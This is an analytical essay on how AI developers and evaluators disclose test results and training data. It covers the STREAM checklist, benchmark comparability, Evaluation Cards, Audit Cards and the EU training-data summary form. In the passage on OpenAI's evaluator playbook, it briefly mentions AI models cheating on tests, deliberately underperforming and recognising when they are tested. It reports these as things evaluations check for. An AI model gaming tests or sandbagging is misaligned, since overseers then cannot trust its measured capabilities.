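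The grading involved judgement, and Reed and colleagues expect that reasonable people using the same rubric would disagree with some of their marks. All three graders helped to write STREAM, which presumably made them consistent, so the study can't show whether an outsider would grade the same way. Only one of them made the initial assessment of Google's report, which got the lowest marks, although all three reviewed that assessment afterwards. STREAM requires developers who use human graders to report how well the graders agreed, but Reed and colleagues give no such figure for their own grading in the paper.

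The large differences are therefore more trustworthy than the small ones. Strict marking is unlikely to explain the gap between Google's 5 of 19 and Anthropic's 11 of 23. Anyone can check whether a report includes a sample question, but whether its description of elicitation is "sufficient" is much more a matter of opinion.

### Complete reports of different tests

If OpenAI and Anthropic had both met every criterion in spring 2025, readers would have known the answer formats, question sets, human groups and margins of error, and would have seen that the two virology scores were not comparable. In FASB's terms, different things would have looked different. But readers still couldn't have told whether o3 or Claude Opus 4 was better at the test, because the companies had run different versions of it.

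McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so a report can meet every criterion even if its tests are badly flawed. They warn against using STREAM marks to judge whether a model is safe.

The checklist also lets developers choose their own summary statistics. Alder counted single answers and Birch counted a question as correct if any of ten answers was right, yet both could earn full marks by describing what they did. Developers can also choose how to measure uncertainty. The GPT-5 card gives SecureBio's result for o3 as 42.0%, plus or minus 0.9 points, the standard deviation across ten runs of the same questions. The 95% margin for how o3 would do on other questions of the same kind is about 5.4 points, assuming 322 questions, SecureBio's count for the test in 2026. Both are legitimate measures of uncertainty, but the second is six times as wide. OpenAI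 warned in the o3 card that its own method mainly captures the variation between attempts and can produce intervals that are too narrow.

Even readers who know about a difference in setup cannot always correct for it. In SecureBio's tests for the GPT-5 card, the ordinary model scored 41.4% on the virology test, and a version trained to answer even dangerous requests scored 37.7%. A reader who assumed that safeguards lower the score by causing refusals would have adjusted the ordinary model's score upwards, when the version without them scored lower.

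Models can be compared when a single tester runs them all under the same conditions. SecureBio did this with the text-only part of the virology test, again for the GPT-5 card. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 46.0%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 45.8% and o3 scored 44.8%, with standard deviations between 1.8 and 3.3 points, so the three models performed about equally well. Readers could not have learned this from separate company reports, however complete, if each company had chosen its own version of the test. Thousands of other published benchmark results also differ in setup.

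### Disclosure standards in 2026

STREAM's first version covers one kind of test in one field, and McCaslin and colleagues meant it as a starting point. By 2026 other organisations had written standards for related areas. SecureBio follows practices that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union set out shared methods in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

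SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives, in one short passage, the number of questions, the spread of the scores, the minimum number of runs, the number of refusals (none) and a comparison with human experts. It also mentions that OpenAI's content filter was off. The passage therefore includes both the margin of error that OpenAI and Anthropic left out in 2025 and the human comparison that Google left out.

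OpenAI has made its own proposal. In OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company announces that it helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI. It also lists what assessments of the most capable models "increasingly need to disclose". The fuller list is in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and has six parts:

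- the claim that the test supports: a comparison of systems, an estimate of the most a system can do, or a test of safeguards
- the content of the tasks, in enough detail to show what they measure
- the system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and harness (the software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of its work)
- the budget, such as the number of attempts, the time and the cost
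- the elicitation methods
- the checks for anything that could distort the score, such as cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance or answers the model had already seen

These recommendations are for outside evaluators, and OpenAI makes them subject to security and confidentiality. They go beyond STREAM in places, for example by covering cheating and deliberate underperformance, for which STREAM has no criterion. Both matter more now that models work as agents and sometimes recognise tests. But OpenAI's list includes neither a human baseline nor a confidence interval, so all three reports from spring 2025 could have complied with it despite their omissions.

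OpenAI's requirement to state the claim addresses comparison more directly than anything in STREAM. OpenAI says that an evaluator who wants to claim that one system outperforms another should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either the same harness for every system or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. An evaluator who wants to know the most a system can do should instead use the strongest setup available for that system, which may not suit any other.

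These aims conflict. A shared harness can make a model look weaker than it is if the harness lacks a feature the model needs for long tasks. A small budget can do the same. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the budget raised performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the largest budget tested. A score from a fair comparison may therefore be a poor guide to the danger, so a developer that reports only one score has to choose between comparing models fairly and showing how dangerous its own model could be.

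Shared conditions also need maintenance, because tests change. OpenAI praises METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, for announcing when it added tasks and moved to new testing software, and for retesting models under the new setup. SecureBio's tests of o1 and o3 on the harder virology questions served the same purpose, and the nine-point gain appeared only then.

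## A machine-readable record of test results

Retesting old models under new conditions is expensive. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) estimate that rerunning just the tests in their collection of published results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agents or repeated runs. Most published scores will never be rerun, so readers need a way to tell which ones they can compare without retesting.

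*Evaluation Cards*, which the EvalEval Coalition released in June 2026, is an attempt to do this with software. The coalition does not ask developers to fill in another form. It argues that new forms duplicate the work of writing model cards, and that developers have mostly ignored them. Its software collects results that are already public and joins three kinds of information:

- results of test runs, from Every Eval Ever, the public store that Batzner and colleagues built
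- descriptions of benchmarks, which another program drafts with a language model from papers and dataset pages
- facts about models, such as release dates, from public catalogues

The store accepts incomplete records, including scores with no known settings. The coalition leaves missing settings blank rather than estimating them.

To join these sources, the software has to recognise when different names refer to the same thing. The same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in three places. In random samples of 200 names of each kind, the coalition found that the software correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. The benchmark errors matter for the audit described below.

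### Five levels

Most results tables list a model, a benchmark name and a score. *Evaluation Cards* replaces the benchmark name with a path of up to five levels. Its example is a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH".

| Level | Meaning | GPT-5 example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
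| Benchmark | One test with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The score therefore means that GPT-5 got 99.4% on the advanced-math part of MATH-500, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. The record also holds GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 from three organisations, which range from 84.7% to 98.9%, and the highest of these is also from Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw 99.4% and 98.9% in two tables, both labelled "MATH", could not tell whether one was a mistake. The path at least shows that the 99.4% covers only one part of the benchmark.

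The metric level matters because scores with the same label can be calculated differently. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is 5.47 if the tester divides the total error by the number of tokens (word fragments) and 8.79 if the tester divides it by the number of words. The "accuracy" scores of Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, have the same problem. *Evaluation Cards* has a separate metric for Birch's best-of-ten scoring, which records the number of attempts, but the software could file Birch's 60% under that metric only if Birch disclosed its scoring method.

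The software also handles the parts of a composite score separately. For example, one record from Stanford's HELM test suite gives GPT-4o a mean score of 0.634 and separate scores on five benchmarks. The software lists each benchmark score beside other organisations' results for the same benchmark and excludes the mean from its overall rankings.

Assigning the levels takes judgement. The paper lists MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a benchmark, but the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* guide puts it one level higher, as a composite.

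### Four signals

For each entry, the software calculates four "interpretive signals".

| Signal | What the software checks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature (how random the model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer, with further items for agents | A flag if anything is missing |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its reporting have content | A score from 0 to 1 |
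| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and which risks are associated with the benchmark | Labels |
| Comparability | Whether different reports of one model's score disagree | A flag above a 5% threshold |

The coalition gives no grades or pass marks, whereas the STREAM checklist awards points.

To calculate divergence, the software takes the highest and lowest scores reported for the same model, benchmark and metric, and divides the gap between them by the full range of the scale:

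divergence = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The software flags scores that differ by more than five points on a scale from 0% to 100%. The scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, for example, differ by 14.2 points. The software compares scores from different setups used by one reporter, as well as scores from different reporters.

A single threshold is easy to understand but ignores the number of questions. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers is 6.7 points, which raises a flag even though it could easily be luck. The threshold can also miss important differences near the top of the scale. The prompt-injection scores in OpenAI's September card, 96.23% and 99.79%, were less than four points apart despite the 18-fold difference in failures. If two testers had reported those scores for the same model, the software would not have flagged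 the difference.

More seriously, the comparability flag only compares reports about the same model, not results for different models. If a single organisation tested Alder's model and another tested Birch's in a different setup, neither score would get a flag. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* says that the site flags illegitimate comparisons, but a missing flag may only mean that there was no other report on the same model to check against.

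### What the audit counted

In June 2026 the record covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews with prospective users, but its main text gives 101,955 and 12. The three main findings each have a different denominator.

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
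| Only one party reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores diverge by more than 5% | 51.9% | 181 groups with the same model, benchmark and metric, and more than one organisation |

One combination can have several results, so there are about twice as many results as combinations. Of the 50,461 combinations, 95.6% had no recorded maximum answer length and 93.9% had no recorded temperature. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

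A blank does not prove that a developer withheld information. The software takes many results from leaderboards, and it may miss a setting that the developer reported in a footnote or a separate paper. *Evaluation Cards* allows for this, but the coalition's guide for policymakers calls an undisclosed detail "a claim intentionally not made", which assumes a motive that the record can't show.

A few large sources can also dominate such a count. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the rows in their store did not identify the service that ran the model. When they gave each of the 31 reporting formats equal weight, the share fell to 73%. The 96.5% may likewise reflect the typical record more than the typical tester.

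The audit also found that the median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, the equivalent of three fields out of 28. This score mostly reflects how many benchmarks the coalition's software has described so far, rather than how well their creators documented them. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a machine-written description in the record, so the median benchmark has none. Among the benchmarks on GPT-5's page, completeness was 93% for those with a description and 11% for those without.

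The 51.9% is 94 of 181 groups, but *Evaluation Cards* also reports that scores diverged in only 7.2% (about 65) of the roughly 900 pairs that more than one party had reported. The 181 groups can belong to at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 of the 900 pairs had no results that the software could compare, and the 7.2% includes them as if they agreed. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often comparable results disagree, although it comes from a small and probably unrepresentative set.

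Errors in matching names could distort both of the other comparisons. If the software files one benchmark under two names, two organisations that ran the same test each appear to be the only one reporting it, which inflates the 98.2% figure. If it merges two different benchmarks, their scores look like differing results on the same test, which inflates the 51.9% figure. The coalition acknowledges both problems.

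The MMLU-Pro results show how much depends on what counts as "the same test". The paper's written walkthrough lists six models whose scores diverged across organisations, while a screenshot of the site's comparability panel shows 82 out of 172. The panel compares every source that reports the benchmark, whereas the walkthrough probably kept some of their metrics separate.

One of the 82 is QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with scores of 76.40, 70.41 and 11.96. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the lowest score is close to what guessing would produce. A failed test run is a more likely explanation for that score than a weak model.

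Individual answers can sometimes settle such cases. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their results with the official ones, question by question. On one reasoning test, Pythia's official answers were blank and had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced answers and got a few right. On another test, the official run and the rerun had used different questions, although both followed the same recipe. An average score would have revealed neither problem. Even with the answers, the researchers could not always find the cause of a disagreement, because the record lacked details of how the original testers ran the model.

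The coalition has since changed its measures. In November 2026, the project's home page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, put the share of combinations missing a setup item at 78%, down from 96.5%. This drop isn't evidence that developers had become more open, because both the record and the test had changed. The record had grown to 134,652 combinations, and the coalition's *How the four signals are computed* describes a new test with eight items, each counted only where it applies. The new test is stricter in some ways, such as requiring the version of the testing software, and looser in others, such as accepting any of several settings in place of temperature. The guide for policymakers still puts the share of fully documented scores at about 3%, while the home page implies 22%.

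### One record, two views

The site shows the same records in a research view and a summary view. When settings are missing, the research view lists them by name, while the summary view shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary view also has three fixed lines for each benchmark: what it measures, its main caveat and its intended users. These lines ensure that one caveat is displayed prominently, which few developers' cards do. The coalition added the summary view because every policy specialist it interviewed wanted clear conclusions and had little time to piece them together.

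The default summary view simplifies both the language and the scores. When a model has several results on one benchmark, the view shows their median. For QwQ-32B, the median of the three MMLU-Pro scores is 70.41, a reasonable summary if the lowest score came from a failed run. But the median of two results is their midpoint. *Evaluation Cards* mentions MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2. If those were the only two, the summary view would show about 41%, a score nobody measured. The two scores may also belong to different models, since Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the example does not specify which was tested.

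The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* says the site never silently merges results from developers and outsiders. The research view does keep them separate, listing each result with its source and settings. A policy reader who stays in the summary view sees one number and learns that the sources disagree only by noticing a separate warning.

### EvalCards and Audit Cards

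Two earlier proposals would have people fill in the forms. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary of a model's evaluations, with fields for the kinds of input and output tested, the languages tested, scores on capability and safety benchmarks, and risk assessments by outsiders. They tried it out by completing cards for three models from public documents.

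The blank fields were informative. The card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 lists 13 benchmark scores, but Dhar and colleagues could not establish the metric for any of them, and they found no safety scores or outside risk assessments to enter. The field for languages tested was also useful. The developers of Qwen3-4B-Base advertised training in 119 languages, but Dhar and colleagues could trace tests in only 63.

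One pair of columns can mislead readers. Each score goes under either "zero-shot", meaning the model saw no worked examples, or "alternative prompting". For Qwen and Gemini, Dhar and colleagues often could not find out which was right, so they put those scores under "alternative prompting". They explain this in the paper, but anyone who reads only the column heading will conclude that the developers used a method other than zero-shot. *Evaluation Cards* avoids this by leaving the field blank when the setup is unknown. Dhar and colleagues call their format preliminary and want studies of whether readers can use it to find test conditions and spot unsupported claims.

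*Evaluation Cards* is weaker at describing who ran a test. It labels each result as coming from the developer, an outsider or both together, and relies on contributors to state the relationship accurately. If a developer chooses and pays an outside tester and gives them two days with a restricted model, the result gets the same label as one from a university team with full access and no time limit.

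*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the information a reader would need to tell those testers apart. An audit card covers the testers' expertise and background, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The testers also use it to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Developers could include an audit card as a section of a system card.

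Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. They scored only disclosure, so a report could get full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

| Part of the audit card | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Testers' identity and expertise | 0.75 |
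| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports disclosed anything about selection or payment, mostly for the people who provided human scores for comparison. None stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

This information is hard to turn into data because a person has to judge whether a tester's explanation of a conflict of interest is convincing, whereas software can compare two temperature settings. Testers may also fill required explanations with boilerplate, and Staufer and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify them. The two designs could be combined by attaching an audit card to each outside tester's results in the larger record.

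### Forms filled in by software

Filling in forms takes time, so companies have begun to automate it. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a tool that reads a model's code, configuration files and documentation and produces a model card in about a minute. For each field, the tool retrieves passages that seem relevant, and a language model writes an entry in the style NVIDIA's template prescribes. A person can edit the card before publishing it.

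NVIDIA reports that on third-party models the tool filled in 91% of fields and that 76% of the completed fields were accurate, though its results table gives slightly different averages of about 89% and 80%. On a card with 100 fields, the reported rates would give 69 correct entries, 22 wrong ones and nine blanks. The card would look nearly complete, and a reader could see the blanks but would have no way to tell which entries were wrong.

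NVIDIA then removed the documentation files for five models and ran the tool on what was left. Completion fell to 61% and accuracy fell from 76% to 28%. The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because NVIDIA calculated the first over the fields the tool had completed and the second over the fields NVIDIA could verify. Even if all 100 fields were verifiable, only 28 entries would be correct, so at least 33 of the 61 completed fields were wrong or impossible to verify. These figures are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's claim that the tool marks gaps as "not found" instead of guessing.

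Such errors weaken one of the main arguments for a fixed format, which is that omissions show up as blanks. A language model can write a plausible entry for almost any field, and readers cannot tell from the entry whether it is based on a document or on a guess from the code. Completion rates then depend as much on the software's ability to write plausible entries as on the developer's openness. An entry can also pass NVIDIA's check and still be untrue, because NVIDIA compared the fields with the model's documentation, which may be out of date.

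*Evaluation Cards* has had the same problem on a small scale. The coalition used a language model to sort its 635 benchmarks into subjects using only their names. The model put JudgeBench, a test of how well AI systems grade answers, under law, and LLM-Stats, a website that collects scores, under mathematics. People reviewed the list and changed 17 entries. Before that review, every benchmark had a category, so there were no blank entries to show where the mistakes were.

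The program that drafts the coalition's benchmark descriptions stores the source and supporting evidence for its entries, and flags entries that the source does not seem to support. A reader can then check a doubtful entry without searching a whole paper. But the program does not catch omissions within a field. If a benchmark has a serious flaw and a trivial one, an entry that mentions only the trivial one is accurate and counts as complete.

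## The European Union's compulsory form for training data

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it, written on the European Commission's template. This form is compulsory, unlike EvalCards and audit cards. It covers training data rather than risk; the EU's Code of Practice lists what a safety report, or Model Report, must contain but leaves its layout open. Even so, dozens of developers have now answered the form's questions in the same order, which makes it the most direct test so far of the effects of a fixed format.

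### What developers fill in

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* in July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The notice names several groups of readers. Copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer may have used need information to enforce their rights. Companies that build products on a model need to judge how varied its data is, and researchers want to study its limitations.

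| Section | Contents | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Company, model and release date; amount and type of text, images, audio and video; languages | Tick boxes, dates, short descriptions |
| Data sources | Public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, AI-generated data, other sources | Yes or no, then a list or description |
| Data processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Descriptions |

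The tick boxes for size cover very broad ranges. For text, a developer chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A model trained on 2 billion tokens gets the same tick as one trained on 9 trillion, 4,500 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the top range for their recent models, and that range has no upper limit. The think tank Open Future had drafted its own blueprint for the template and wanted precise figures. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the Commission settled for approximate ranges.

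Most of the other fields call for prose. The Commission had little choice about this, because the AI Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, require the template to let developers give the summary "in narrative form". The summary should also be comprehensive rather than technically detailed.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks for more detail about some sources than others. Developers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type. They need only say whether they license data from copyright holders and what types of content the licences cover, since the copyright holders already know the terms. They must name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them. They don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

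The most demanding field covers websites that the developer crawled, meaning that an automatic program collected their pages. The developer must list the top 10% of domain names (such as example.com), ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. If a large company crawled a million domains, it would list 100,000, while a small one would list 1,000. The owner of an unlisted site can ask the developer whether it used the site, but the developer doesn't have to answer.

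For this requirement, the Commission's form tells developers to provide a list, perhaps as a downloadable file, but the notice that precedes the form describes the same item as a summary of the list "in a summarised narrative form". According to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, people were unsure how far the requirement went. A list is the more natural reading, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* also refers to a list of the top 10% of domains. But a developer that would rather describe its sources than name them can cite the notice.

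### From five summaries to 80

The duty to publish applied to new models from 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duty until August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for completed forms in January 2026 and found five, as they report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Their *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported in March that the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, still had not published any.

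The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept counting. The August figures below come from its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from the running list in its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date | Summaries found | Models missing a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
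| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The leading developers left the compulsory form blank for most of the year before enforcement began, and the dates on their forms suggest that enforcement led them to fill it in. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025, but the first version of its form is dated 2 July 2026. Meta last updated its form for Muse Spark on 8 July, three months after the model's release, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026). OpenAI last updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) on 30 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) on 29 July, days before the AI Office gained the power to fine companies €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. After enforcement began, OpenAI finished its form for GPT-6 Astra the day before the model's release.

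The number of missing summaries more than doubled between August and December, but the lab was also tracking many more models by then. The share without a summary barely changed, from 34% to 37%, so the increase doesn't show that developers became less willing to publish. These percentages are rough because one form can cover several models. Google's form covers a family of at least eight, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the lab lists as having no summary.

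The Commission lets a developer use one form for several models if the contents would be identical. The lab objects that Google trained its models in significantly different ways, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. If the lab accepted shared forms more readily, Google would have fewer than its current 14 of the 46 entries. Anthropic has six and OpenAI has four.

Maynard, who keeps a separate dataset of the forms, thinks the most informative signal is a missing form. Readers can treat a missing form as a failure only because the law requires companies to publish one. The list of companies without a form has also changed. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

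The forms were harder to find than they should have been. The Commission requires developers to publish them in a clearly visible place and wherever they distribute the model, but the lab found OpenAI's form on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. In its *Recommendations*, the lab proposes that the AI Office host every form on a central portal.

### 242 questions and two grades

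Blankvoort and colleagues divided the form into separate pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them, such as whether the developer names the company responsible and whether the links work. Of these, 46 are about crawled data, 14 about user data and 30 about the document as a whole.

Each question belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Accessibility (whether readers can find and open the information) and comprehension (whether the intended readers can understand it) make up the usefulness grade.

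The researchers gave each question a weight from 1 to 25 according to how important they thought the information was. The score is the share of available points that a form earns:

score = (points earned ÷ maximum possible points) × 100

If a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a developer would score 96% for answering only the heavier one and 4% for answering only the lighter one. The minimum score is 95% for an A+, 90% for an A, 80% for a B+, 75% for a B, 60% for a C+, 50% for a C, 40% for a D+ and 25% for a D.

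The researchers acknowledge that the weights are subjective, and some are hard to understand. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives a weight of 1 to whether a summary is easy to find and 5 to whether it states the company's name. Yet the lab describes finding the summaries as its largest challenge.

The way the AI Accountability Lab scores correctness matters more. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so the lab assumes that an answer is correct unless something in the form contradicts it. A false but consistent answer can therefore earn full marks. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the lab gave Anthropic's form for that model 40% for completeness, 100% for consistency and 84% for correctness. The two higher scores helped raise the form's transparency score to 56%.

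The usefulness scores can also mislead. Anthropic described its private datasets from third parties only as "covering diverse domains and content types", which is too vague to help anyone find out what they contain. Yet the lab gave Anthropic's section on private data 100% for usefulness, and 35% for transparency. The section had no links to check, so its usefulness score depended entirely on whether readers could understand the answers, even if those answers were vague.

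### Why small developers get better grades

By early December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. The 19 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all received grades between C+ and D+.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
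| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative both build open models with far smaller budgets than the companies ranked below them. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can complete the form well, rich companies can too. That is a fair reply to complaints about the paperwork. The worst grades, a D and an F, went to Microsoft's form for its Phi-4 model.

But the form may have been easier for the small developers to fill in. In March, Blankvoort and colleagues reported straight A grades for Apertus, the Swiss model. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. The Swiss team therefore probably had few or no crawled sites to list. A developer that trains mainly on public datasets can name them without revealing much, and it skips the list of crawled websites, which larger companies find the most awkward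 field. The gap in grades partly reflects openness and partly the kind of data each developer uses.

### The same fields in four forms

The field for "the most relevant domain names crawled" best shows how the largest companies responded. The table summarises the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark.

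| Developer | Answer on domain names |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites, regional portals |
| Anthropic | Technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites, maths sites; endings such as .com, .org and .net |
| Google | Educational, government, legal and research websites; an explanation of its crawlers |
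| Meta | A pointer to a web page about its crawlers |

OpenAI and Anthropic gave somewhat more information than Google, and Meta gave only the link, but none of the four companies named any websites. A newspaper publisher could not tell from their answers whether any of them had used its articles.

Still, the form makes the evasion easy to see, because the heading requires domain names and there are none under it.

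Other fields showed real differences between the developers. Under "other sources", Anthropic disclosed that some of its data came from physical texts it had acquired, while OpenAI described tasks that experienced professionals had created for it. OpenAI named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of AI-generated training data, and Google named its Gemini 3 family, but Anthropic listed only types of model, such as "large language models".

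The form makes two companies with similar practices on user data look different. Developers answer yes or no to whether they trained on users' interactions with "the AI model", and then to whether they trained on data from their other products. Anthropic answered yes to both. OpenAI answered no and then yes, citing ChatGPT and Codex as examples. The descriptions under these answers show that both companies train on people's chats, subject to users' settings, but someone who sorted the forms by the first answer would conclude that only Anthropic does. OpenAI may have taken "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which the public couldn't use until its release.

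Developers must also tick yes or no to show whether they have licensing deals with copyright holders. Anthropic answered yes. OpenAI added a third box marked "Other", ticked it, and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. This may accurately describe complicated contracts, but software that compares the forms won't find a yes or a no.

Some answers fit the field but are hard to interpret. OpenAI gave its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, though the company was founded in 2015. The earlier date may refer to the age of the material. OpenAI also ticked text, images, audio and video under public datasets, but the only dataset it named was Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, which it listed as a source of text. If that list is complete, no public dataset made up more than 3% of its public images, audio or video. That would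 require at least 34 datasets of each type, because 33 datasets at 3% each make only 99%. This is possible, but readers cannot check it.

The lab's grades reduce all these answers to two letters. The table compares the lab's usefulness scores for Claude Opus 5 with those in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026).

| Part of the form | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44% | 8% |
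| Crawled data | 24% | 24% |
| User data | 50% | 50% |
| AI-generated and other data | 41% | 71% |
| Whole form | 49% (D+) | 48% (D+) |

OpenAI and Anthropic both received a D+, but they had different strengths. OpenAI gave much more useful information about AI-generated data, while Anthropic scored higher for usefulness on public datasets, even though its answers there scored only 18% for completeness, against 82% for OpenAI's. The lab marked OpenAI down on public datasets partly because non-experts would struggle with its language.

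The grade for GPT-5.5 may also be out of date. The lab assessed a form from 26 June, which OpenAI updated on 29 July. OpenAI still calls the form version 1, so readers cannot tell from the version number that the text may have changed.

### California's list without a form

California's law AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data but provides no form for it. The law lists 12 kinds of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, but does not define how much detail is enough.

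The first disclosures looked different but were equally general. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, OpenAI posted a short summary that touched on all 12 items, while Anthropic posted a numbered document with more explanation. Neither company named a dataset. Meta answers similar questions on its own page, where it says its datasets "may include" names and other details that people share publicly.

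Comparing what the same companies told California and the EU gives some idea of what the form added. OpenAI did not tell California how it collected public data, but in its EU form it named its crawler, GPTBot. Both OpenAI and Anthropic named Common Crawl in their EU forms. The fixed layout can't explain all of the added detail, because the EU forms came months later and under the threat of large fines. The Commission's form also has a separate field for the crawler's name, which is hard to fill in with a generality.

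The companies did not give the domain names even though the form has a specific field for them, probably because this would be riskier than naming their crawlers or public datasets. Website owners can already see GPTBot in their visitor logs, and Common Crawl is a well-known public archive. A list of crawled sites would show thousands of publishers that a company had used their work, and AI developers are already fighting copyright cases.

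Developers publicly object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. They spend a great deal on selecting, combining and cleaning data, and industry groups argue that detailed disclosures would let rivals copy their methods. xAI has sued California, arguing that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing.

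The objection has some force for the domain list, since knowing which sites contribute most could save a competitor work. It is weaker for the EU form as a whole, because the Commission does not require developers to disclose the proportions of the data mix and lets them keep most private datasets anonymous. The objection also does not explain answers such as Google's, which named no public datasets, since anyone can download those.

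Orr doubts that more detailed lists would be enough. People can learn little from a list of a dataset's contents about why the developer included them or how to challenge that choice. Developers build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps, leaving out the points at which they could have decided differently.

Orr gives web crawlers as an example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run them, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or choose which to collect first. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. In the EU form, developers say whether their crawlers respect paywalls and opt-outs, but nothing prompts them to explain how the crawlers prioritise pages. Even a complete list of domains would therefore show the resulting imbalance without explaining what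 caused it.

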